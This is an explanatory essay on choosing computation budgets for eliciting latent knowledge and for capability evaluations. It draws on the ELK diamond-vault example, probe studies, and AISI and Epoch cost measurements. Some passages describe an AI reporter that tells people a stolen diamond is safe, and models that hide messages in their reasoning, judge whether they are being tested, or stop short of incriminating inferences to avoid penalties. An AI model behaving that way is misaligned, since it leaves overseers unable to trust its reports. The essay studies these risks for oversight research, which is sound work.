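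Zhou and Lu say their construction doesn't show that written and latent reasoning are equivalent in general. It starts with the input already arranged in the model's memory, and they don't count the work of putting it there. The tokens encode a machine's state and are not readable sentences, and there is no evidence that training would produce such a model.

### Which conversions hold

No exchange rate can hold for all tasks and all systems. For FLOP and depth, this follows from arithmetic alone, because developers can build wide, shallow networks or narrow, deep ones, as systems B and C illustrate. The case against a fixed rate between tokens and loops depends on theorems about ideal networks, and partly on unproved conjectures. Measurements of trained models also suggest that the rate is not fixed. The value of repeating a block, which Schwethelm and colleagues express as the exponent φ,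 changed with the training method even when the block stayed the same size.

An evaluator can convert one budget exactly into another within one system if the prompt, the number of loops and the way of generating text are fixed. For system A with its 100-token prompt, a limit of 300 generated tokens allows the same runs as a limit of 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP or a limit of 9,600 layers in the whole chain. This conversion would be wrong for B or C.

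Some conversions also hold in one direction. Zhou and Lu cite a proof by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues that a looped model can reproduce T steps of written reasoning with T loops. If the model makes no random choices, a budget of T loops therefore allows, in principle, at least as much as a budget of T tokens. A FLOP limit similarly limits serial depth, because each operation can add at most one step to the chain. That bound is very loose. A limit of 2 × 10¹³ FLOP would allow a chain of 20 trillion steps, while system C, which uses the whole budget, has a chain of about 12,000.

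## Which budget suits eliciting latent knowledge

Work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) usually concerns a single model, and often a single output, so it matters less that budgets don't convert between systems. But the budget must cover the facts people worry a model might leave out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the problem with an example of such facts.

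### The stolen diamond

An AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, uses the camera's images and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video would look good to people.

The video may show a diamond because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera, and people can't tell the difference. In the theft cases, the predictor still got the video right, which suggests that it modeled what the thief would do. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

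People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. An honest reporter would do well on these cases, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the second reports that the diamond is safe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behaviour guarantees an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. This is a reason to look inside the model. Researchers with that access can also count its loops, layers and operations, so it matters less for ELK that outsiders can't.

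### Knowledge and cost in the 2021 report

Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they don't define knowledge formally. For example, the question is about something in the real world, and the model understands the words people use. Two of the features concern computation. Something in the model's computation correlates reliably with the fact, and that correlation helps the model predict well, including on the particular input in question. They say these features aren't necessary conditions for knowledge, and they don't expect a formal definition until someone solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

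The report's limit on computation applies to the solution. A model that can answer questions must run in about the same time as the original and take a similar amount of computation to train. Otherwise, developers would have an incentive to use the model that doesn't answer them but needs less time or computation.

Christiano and colleagues also consider using computation to favour the honest reporter. One proposal penalises a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation the predictor needed to produce the states the reporter reads. Suppose the predictor uses 100 units of computation to reach the theft and another 900 to reach a later moment when the thief's fake screen rips and the camera shows the empty pedestal. An honest reporter can answer after the first 100 units, but one that imitates a human viewer needs all 1,000, because the viewer's belief depends on the rip.

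The proposal fails if the thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. A reporter that answers at that point saves computation but wrongly reports the diamond is safe. Limiting computation therefore doesn't guarantee an honest report, even if the limit correctly identifies what the model knows.

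The report's sample code for this penalty measures clock time. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice one would calculate the time from the network's design and the input, which would avoid most of the problems of timing a run on particular hardware.

### Computed, derivable and stored facts

In the diamond example, people might want to know facts of several kinds.

- A *computed* fact is one that the model worked out during the run that produced its output. The predictor works out that the thief has tampered with the camera because the picture depends on it.
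- A *derivable* fact is one that the model could work out with more computation. The predictor might have enough information to tell whether a guard could still reach the gate before the thief, but the picture doesn't depend on this, so it never does the calculation.
- A *stored* fact is in the model's weights but played no part in the run. For example, the predictor may have learned in training that the manufacturer recalled the vault's lock.

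Friedl and colleagues mention that an AI might infer more than people because it has more computation, but they set this possibility aside and assume that everyone makes the best possible use of their own model of the world. This assumption simplifies the proof, but like logical omniscience, it removes the difference between computed and derivable facts that a budget would measure.

One could try to capture the computed facts by setting the budget to the computation the original run used, plus a little for giving the answer. Under the schema for budget-relative knowledge, the model would then know whatever it could answer in a new run within that limit. Whatever unit the budget is measured in, this includes the computed facts, if the new run can repeat the original computation and report the result. It also includes any stored fact that the model can recall when asked, since recall usually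 takes little computation. Which derivable facts it includes depends on the unit.

| Budget variable | Derivable facts included |
|---|---|
| Tokens generated or forward passes | Those the model can reach with more loops or supplied filler |
| Latent iterations per token | Those it can reach by writing more tokens |
| Floating-point operations (FLOP) | Those it can reach by using the same amount of arithmetic differently |
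| Wall-clock time | Those it can reach on faster hardware |
| Serial depth of the whole chain | Those it can reach with more parallel work |
| Opaque serial depth | Those it can reach with more readable reasoning or parallel work |

The FLOP limit can allow a lot of extra reasoning. Suppose the predictor has 10 billion parameters and processes a video of 10,000 tokens, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, not counting attention. If the new prompt is a 100-token description of the theft, the same limit leaves room for 9,900 tokens of written reasoning. The model could use them to work out many things that it didn't work out in the original run.

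None of these limits includes only the facts the model computed, because an amount of computation doesn't specify which computation took place. To isolate those facts, a researcher has to save the internal states from the original run and test what a simple reader can extract from them. The budget variable then measures the reader's additional computation.

### The argument from the computation performed

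The argument for basing the budget on the original run has five steps.

1. ELK is concerned with facts that shaped the model's output.
2. A fact can shape an output only through the computation that produced it.
3. The budget should therefore cover all the computation in that run, and it doesn't need to cover anything else.
4. A looped model does much of its computation without writing anything, and a limit on written tokens doesn't measure that work.
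5. The budget should therefore be the computation the model actually performed, not a number of tokens.

This argument is a reconstruction, and only the first two of its five steps have support in the 2021 report. The first follows the criterion that the relevant feature must help the model predict well on the input in question, although Christiano and colleagues offer this as evidence of knowledge and don't require it. They state a version of the second for a predictor that reasons with an explicit network of probabilities. If tampering leads it to predict that the camera will show a diamond, the probabilities it infers must reflect the tampering somewhere.

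The second step is less secure for a real neural network. In training, a predictor might learn that the picture usually stays the same after someone puts a ladder under the camera. It could then predict the picture correctly without representing a theft. Past thefts shaped its weights, but in this run it uses only the ladder and the pattern it learned. Then it seems right to say that the predictor didn't know about the theft.

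Two runs of a looped predictor illustrate the fourth step. If the predictor uses four loops per token in one run and 64 in the other, but writes the same number of tokens in both, a token limit treats the runs as equal. Yet the predictor may have worked out the theft only in the 64-loop run, and someone who read only the text would miss that.

If a model writes out its reasoning, the run has to include the whole reply, because a fact could emerge over several hundred tokens without being present in any single forward pass. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that does calculations in a scratch space, and note that latent knowledge can arise both in the model that chooses the calculations and in the calculations themselves. Opaque serial depth resets at each readable token, so it wouldn't measure the whole computation that led to such a fact.

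### Stored facts and hidden knowledge

One objection is that stored facts can matter even if the model didn't use them. The vault's owner would want to know about the recalled lock, even though the predicted video didn't depend on it.

One reply is that the owner can ask about the lock directly, though this works only if the owner knows what to ask and the model answers correctly. Asking starts a new run, and a claim about what the model can answer in that run can have its own budget. The 2021 report also has a narrower aim than bringing out everything a model has learned. Its main aim is to distinguish cases where things look normal because they are normal from cases where something else makes them look normal.

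In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that models often fail to give answers they can recognise as correct. They used about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a particular book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. If a model's answers did not include the correct answer from the dataset, they added it.

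They measured knowledge by how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Every correct answer is paired with every incorrect one, and the measure for a question is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, which the researchers call perfect knowledge. *External* scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. One is the probability of generating the answer, and another is the probability of generating "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe applied to the model's internal state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer.

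One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

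On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. It was 12.5% for the larger Qwen3-32B, in a test with 200 samples per question. These results show that the gap exists in several models, but they don't establish how large it is in today's biggest ones.

The probe could have learned the facts during its own training, so Gekhman and colleagues made sure its training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions. They also checked that facts from the training questions didn't help with the test.

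For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never written it in those samples. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

This result is more surprising when there are more candidates. A random ranking of six would put any given one first a sixth of the time, but luck is a poor explanation when there are dozens. The probe's training is also unlikely to have biased it toward unwritten answers. Its correct examples were answers the model gave as its first choice, and its incorrect ones came from more random sampling. If the probe had learned to prefer answers the model was likely to write, it would have ranked the unwritten ones lower.

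These results support the objection about stored facts, but they don't show that a model has worked out the right answer when it writes a wrong one. The probe reads a new run in which the model processes "Volvo Buses" in its input. The model may never have represented that answer in the original run, when it wrote "BMW". The experiment shows that a model can recognise an answer it fails to produce. A budget based on the original run excludes this knowledge, so a researcher who cares about it needs to make a separate claim and say who supplied the candidate answers.

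### Repeated sampling as a budget

A claim that a model never gives an answer depends on how many times someone asked. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples and a 95% chance of appearing in about 3,000. If a correct answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its probability could be as high as about 0.3%. More sampling might find some of the answers missing from Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, but others may be too improbable to appear in any practical number of samples.

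The budget variables count these samples very differently. The figures in the table are for a model with nine billion parameters, a 50-token question and five-token answers. The samples run in parallel and share the processing of the question. The figures leave out attention.

| Cost | One answer | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 5 | 5,000 |
| FLOP | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 × 10¹³ |
| Longest chain | 5 passes | 5 passes |
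| Longest unreadable chain | 1 pass | 1 pass |

A limit on serial depth or opaque serial depth that allows one guess also allows a thousand. Going from one guess to a thousand multiplies tokens by 1,000 and FLOP by 92, so a budget in either can limit sampling.

Elicitation also requires a way to pick the right answer from the samples. Gekhman and colleagues compared several methods and averaged each one's accuracy over the three models.

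| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, choosing the most probable token each time | 21.2% |
| The most common of 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| The probe's choice among 1,000 answers | 23.7% |
| The probe's choice, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge's choice among 1,000 answers | 44.3% |

The 44.3% figure at a budget of 1,000 samples includes the perfect judge's knowledge of which answers are correct, so it doesn't measure what the models alone knew. The 32.0% figure also depends on outside help, because the researchers supplied answers that the models hadn't written. The other three figures describe procedures that someone could use without knowing the answers. The probe's choice is the most accurate of these, but it gains only 2.5 percentage points over a single answer and takes roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic.

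For ELK, a better use of computation may be to read the model's internal state. Scoring one candidate answer to the question in the cost table takes about 10¹² FLOP, while drawing a thousand samples takes about 90 times as many and may never produce the right answer. Scoring requires a candidate to test, which the vault's owner has because the diamond is either in the room or not.

### Facts that are hard to read

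People may not be able to extract a fact even if the predictor has computed it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at every point in space. To find the diamond, a reader has to search all the points. Each check is simple, but a predictor with 10¹³ variables could require a huge number of checks. In the worst case, the rule for translating the internal state into a human concept is more complex than the predictor. A reader powerful enough to apply that rule could also make up an answer that people would find convincing.

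Encryption shows why a model can fail to know something even when its internal state contains the necessary information. Suppose the thief leaves an encrypted note in front of the camera. To predict the picture, the model must represent every character of the note, and unlimited computation might recover the message from them. But if the encryption is good, neither the model nor any practical reader can decrypt it, so it would be strange to say that the model had worked out what the note says.

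A researcher can address this by using only readers that are too simple to solve the problem alone, as the schema requires. The researcher should also change the states the reader uses and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. Brauer and colleagues did this kind of test by copying internal states between runs on arithmetic questions. The test matters because a fact can be readable without being used. Zhou and colleagues found that answers became readable several loops before their models could build on them.

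This reply has a drawback, because some facts that shaped the output count as unknown if no simple reader can find them. In the vault example, these may be the most dangerous facts. A probe that finds no sign of tampering is therefore weak evidence that the predictor didn't know about it.

### A profile instead of a threshold

Any limit also excludes facts just beyond it. Suppose the model worked out in its original run that someone tampered with the camera and that only one guard had access to it, but never combined the two facts. Under a budget equal to that run, the model wouldn't count as knowing that the guard did it, although one more step would give the answer. Allowing an extra step wouldn't solve the problem, because other facts would then be one step too far. If developers used a strict limit and penalised models for computing incriminating facts without reporting them, they might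 also get models that stop just before the incriminating step.

A researcher could instead report how much computation, beyond the original run, is needed to answer each question reliably. The table gives invented figures for a predictor with 10 billion parameters and a width of about 5,000.

| Question | Cheapest reliable method | Extra FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone tamper with the camera? | A linear probe on one internal state | 10⁴ |
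| Did the guard do it? | A direct question and answer, 25 tokens in total | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Did the manufacturer recall the lock? | A direct question and answer, 25 tokens in total | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Can another guard reach the gate before the thief? | 500 tokens of reasoning | 10¹³ |
| What does the encrypted note say? | None | No feasible amount |

The profile shows that the guard's guilt is much closer to what the model has already worked out than the encrypted message is, but it doesn't show which facts shaped the output. The guard's guilt takes one step of inference and the lock's recall takes none, yet both require the same budget to extract, and neither affected the predicted video. Only an intervention on the original run can test whether a fact affected the output.

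Gekhman and colleagues' K is also graded, but it measures how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones at a fixed budget. A fuller profile could show how K changes as the reader or the model gets more computation. People deciding whether to trust the vault would still need a cutoff, but they could choose it after seeing which facts each option would narrowly exclude.

FLOP is the most useful unit for the extra computation because one total can cover probes, new questions and repeated samples. That total doesn't reflect the order of the operations, so the researcher should also report the serial depth of the extra work. For a looped model, the profile should include the number of loops in the original run and in any new runs.

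## Which budget suits capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what people could do with a model, such as repair software or break into a network. The budget should therefore reflect what those people could spend, rather than what the model computed in one run.

A claim that a model can't do a task is incomplete without a budget, because the model might succeed with a larger one. Under the "at most" rule in the schema for budget-relative knowledge, a failure counts only up to the budget tested, but a reliable success also counts at every larger budget.

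### The score-against-budget curve

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how scores rise with the budget. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and recorded when each attempt first reached its best score. If attempt i ends with score sᵢ and first reaches it after κᵢ tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is

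Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The score-against-budget curve, y(t), is the average over all attempts. It never falls, because an attempt that succeeds at one budget counts as a success at every larger budget. Real users may do worse than the curve suggests, because models can replace a good answer with a worse one, as they often did on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

The slope at the largest budget tested, the cap, helps an evaluator interpret a failure:

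slope = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, expressed in percentage points per tenfold increase. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, the slope is about 10. A steep slope means many failures might become successes at a larger budget, so the score is only a lower bound. A slope near zero is evidence that somewhat more computation of the same kind wouldn't help.

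McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as weak growth, but this threshold is sensitive on small benchmarks. Their FrontierMath set has 12 problems with five attempts each, so a single attempt that first succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which is a slope of 5.5. A model falls below the threshold only if it has no such attempts.

They also compared scores at their own caps with scores at the budgets evaluators typically use. The last column of the table shows each average gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

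| Benchmark | Typical budget and cap, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
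| HealthBench | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond typical levels would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. That conclusion is doubtful for TerminalBench, because the budget was capped at only 37% above the typical level and all six models were still improving at the cap.

The rules of the test also affect the curve. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and an attempt counted as a success if any was right. In half the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. This raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but not for a patient with a medical question.

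Several shorter attempts may still improve results when the curve for one long attempt is flat. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If someone makes ten independent attempts and a rival makes one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the odds favor the first person ten to one. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, provided someone can identify the best result. Four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but their gains eventually slowed. Once a long attempt gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, starting new attempts was a better use of tokens.

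### AISI's token limits

AISI reports cyber results as a time horizon, the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says that this limit understates what the models can do but allows comparisons over time. Without the limit, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

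AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours in May 2026, so the 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation. The trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Few attackers would find that too expensive, so a failure at 10 million tokens is weak evidence that they couldn't use the model.

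A fixed limit also affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator could let the budget grow with the task, for example by allowing a fixed share of what a person would charge. Costs are rising because models are taking on larger tasks, and possibly also because they are spending more relative to the human cost of each task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes these two causes, and a budget that grows with the task would separate them.

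### A time horizon is not a budget

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, also reports time horizons, usually at 50% success. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, and the model may need more or less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the common reading that a 14-hour horizon means the model works for 14 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones in its best run, which had a limit of 100 million tokens. The run took about ten hours and cost about $80, while a person would need roughly six hours for the same steps, according to Bowley's summary of AISI's paper in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. The human time describes the difficulty of the work, and the run's time, cost and token limit describe the budget.

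In a note on capability metrics, METR (2026) plots score against expenditure, with separate curves for people and models. An evaluator can fix the model's expenditure and report its score, or fix a score and report the smallest expenditure that reaches it. This minimum expenditure corresponds to the model's threshold in the schema for budget-relative knowledge.

### Epoch AI's limits in dollars and hours

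*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI that limits both money and time. It contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the argument.

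A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures within the limit, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. When Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent software, Astra solved three more, at costs of between $363 and $1,384 each. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The larger budgets may not account for the whole increase, because the number of attempts and the software also varied.

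A pricing error in the official run provides a cleaner comparison, because the tokens stayed the same and only the prices differed. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch tracked Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost from the token counts and excluded one of Astra's disproofs because it had cost $405. At Sol's prices, the same tokens had cost a little over $200, within the limit. Whether a result fits a dollar limit therefore depends on the prices used, so evaluators need to keep token counts and record the date of the prices.

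The error also allows an estimate of the curve's slope. In the official run, Astra had solved no conjectures at $150, two at $300 and three at $545. Its score rose by 2.9 points between $150 and $300, a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase in spending. Between $272 and $545, the slope was about 5. Three solutions are very few, but they suggest that the score was still rising at the official limit.

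These lower limits aren't quite equivalent to new runs with less money. When Astra had actually spent $300, Epoch's software showed it a remaining balance of about $140, and it might have worked differently if it had been given the true figure. METR notes more generally that scores along one long run match scores from separate runs only if the agent's decisions don't depend on the budget it expects.

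The 72-hour limit had no effect on the official run. Most of Astra's successful attempts cost about $15 per working hour, so a $300 budget would last about 20 hours. A faster but more expensive service could change which limit applies first, so there is good reason to report both.

One failed attempt is also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, even at a fixed budget. Astra solved two of the additional conjectures in only one of three attempts each. On 56 others, Epoch made 172 attempts, or about three each, and none succeeded. A model with a 63% chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The 172 failures together are much stronger evidence that success on such problems is rare at these budgets, but they don't rule out that the model could solve a particular conjecture.

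People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

### Matching the variable to the question

To evaluate who has the resources to use a capability, the budget should be in money or floating-point operations (FLOP). McFadyen and colleagues note that the high end of the curve shows what well-resourced groups could achieve, and the low end shows what people with fewer resources could. Money is better for people who pay a provider, because that is what they spend. FLOP is better for people who run a model on their own chips, or for forecasts that must stay valid when prices change.

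The cost of one successful attempt can be misleading, because users also pay for failures. Irregular proposes *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On Epoch's official figures, it is about $10,000 per conjecture. As the limit rises, cost per success typically falls at first, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then rises as the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. METR adds that the cost should include everything a task requires, such as running experiments.

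More spending improves results on some tests but not others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with both dollars and tokens. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some competitors, and extra spending didn't meaningfully improve results.

The budget should be wall-clock time rather than money if the danger is that a model acts before anyone can respond. For example, if a security team needs 30 minutes to shut down a compromised account, the evaluator should test how much damage agents can do in that time on the fastest hardware an attacker could get, including with many agents working in parallel.

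If the safeguard is a person or program that reads the model's reasoning, opaque serial depth is the more suitable budget because it measures the computation between readable outputs. Ward and colleagues measured a no-CoT horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5. They suggest that this may be enough time to decide whether to obey an instruction or to judge whether a situation is a test, but that it is probably too short for complex long-term plans to gain power.

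Token limits are adequate for comparing successive models in one family if the tokenizer and the number of loops per token stay the same. McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 at equal token budgets. The newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens.

These evaluations count *total tokens*, which include everything the model reads and writes. An agent that takes 100 turns and reads a 100,000-token context each time uses at least 10 million total tokens, even if it writes only 50,000. An evaluator therefore can't compare a total-token limit with a limit on generated tokens, and should report the two counts separately.

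### What outsiders can observe

An outside evaluator can measure money spent and wall-clock time without help. The provider must supply the number of hidden reasoning tokens, as well as the size and loop figures needed to calculate FLOP and serial depth. The provider might also run several hidden attempts and return only the best. Response times give only a rough indication of any of this.

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a restrictive test. Companies should likewise publish what they used when their models succeed. Epoch observes that the most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how many attempts or how much compute they used. Such a result shows that the model can solve the problem at some budget, but outsiders can't tell whether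 they could afford that budget.

Developers can disclose some of the missing information without revealing a model's design. Sheffield and colleagues would like companies to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth and to state the greatest depth they use in practice. For models with adjustable depth, they also think it would be useful to know the usual range and the greatest depth at which the model still performs well. Companies should also disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a deeper one, because the shallower model may learn skills it couldn't have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its reasoning.

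### Reporting depth and measured performance

Developers could report a model's depth, its performance without written reasoning, or both. Sheffield and colleagues argue for including depth because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and can then decide not to train a model that would be too hard to oversee. Developers can test performance only after training has started.

They also argue that depth leaves less room for judgement. Evaluators have not agreed on which tasks to use for measuring how well people can monitor a model, or on how hard to try to bring out its abilities. Similar choices affect tests of no-CoT performance. Ward and colleagues found that the doubling time of the no-CoT horizon varied from 246 to 387 days across subject areas.

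Depth limits how long a hidden chain of steps can be, but doesn't measure how well a model uses those steps. Direct tests measure the combined effects of size, training and loops. Ward and colleagues' direct tests also require little computation per question.

The two measurements complement each other because depth gives an upper bound on hidden serial computation, while no-CoT performance gives a lower bound on what the model can do with it. If a company doubled a model's loops, evaluators could calculate the increase in depth before training, then use no-CoT tests afterwards to check whether the model had become more capable. Measured performance should count for more in decisions about releasing a finished model, because it is closer to the ability that could cause harm. But a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to raise it.

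### The cost of adapting a model

That effort can include *fine-tuning*, or training a model further on examples of the task. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures how few of a model's parameters have to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of the gap. These figures are upper limits on the number of parameters needed, because a better choice of parameters might require fewer. The pattern held when the models had more computation for answering.

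At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes, about the size of two lines of text. One person could find the right values and share them with anyone who has the model. So if users can fine-tune a model, its failure without fine-tuning is weak evidence that they can't get the ability from it.

It is hard to tell in advance whether fine-tuning will bring out an existing ability or teach a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can score the same before fine-tuning. If the ability is latent, people with little data and computation may be able to bring it out.

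The number of trained parameters measures the size of the change to a model, not the computation needed to find it. Fine-tuning even a few of a model's 10 billion parameters on a million tokens of examples takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, because the training still has to run through the whole network in both directions. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the fine-tuning uses about as much computation as 2,000 answers. That would be nearly all of the budget for someone who needs one answer, but a negligible share for someone who needs a million.

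An evaluation should therefore report the resources used for adaptation separately, as it should for a prompt search. For adaptation, these are the number of trained parameters, the amount of data and the FLOP.

### A result in several variables

The table uses Epoch's test of GPT-6 Astra to show what a full report could contain. It combines the test's published results with the slope calculated above and marks where more information would be needed.

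| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Task | Prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, with one attempt at each |
| Adaptation | None reported beyond the agent software |
| Money | At most $300 per attempt; the two successes cost $218 and $247 |
| Working time | At most 72 hours per attempt; the successes took 15 and 16 hours |
| Score within the limit | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Slope at $300 | About 10 points per tenfold increase, from two solutions |
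| Score beyond the limit | 3 of 68 at about $545 per attempt; 5 of 68 over all attempts |
| Tokens | Total and generated tokens, from the logs of each attempt |
| FLOP | Requires size and loop figures from OpenAI |
| Serial depth | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, according to OpenAI |

The negative result could then read: "With this agent software and one attempt of up to $300 at September 2026 prices, the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra produced no verified proof or disproof for 66 of the 68 conjectures." The word "verified" is needed because Astra may have found a correct argument but reached the spending limit before writing it in Lean.
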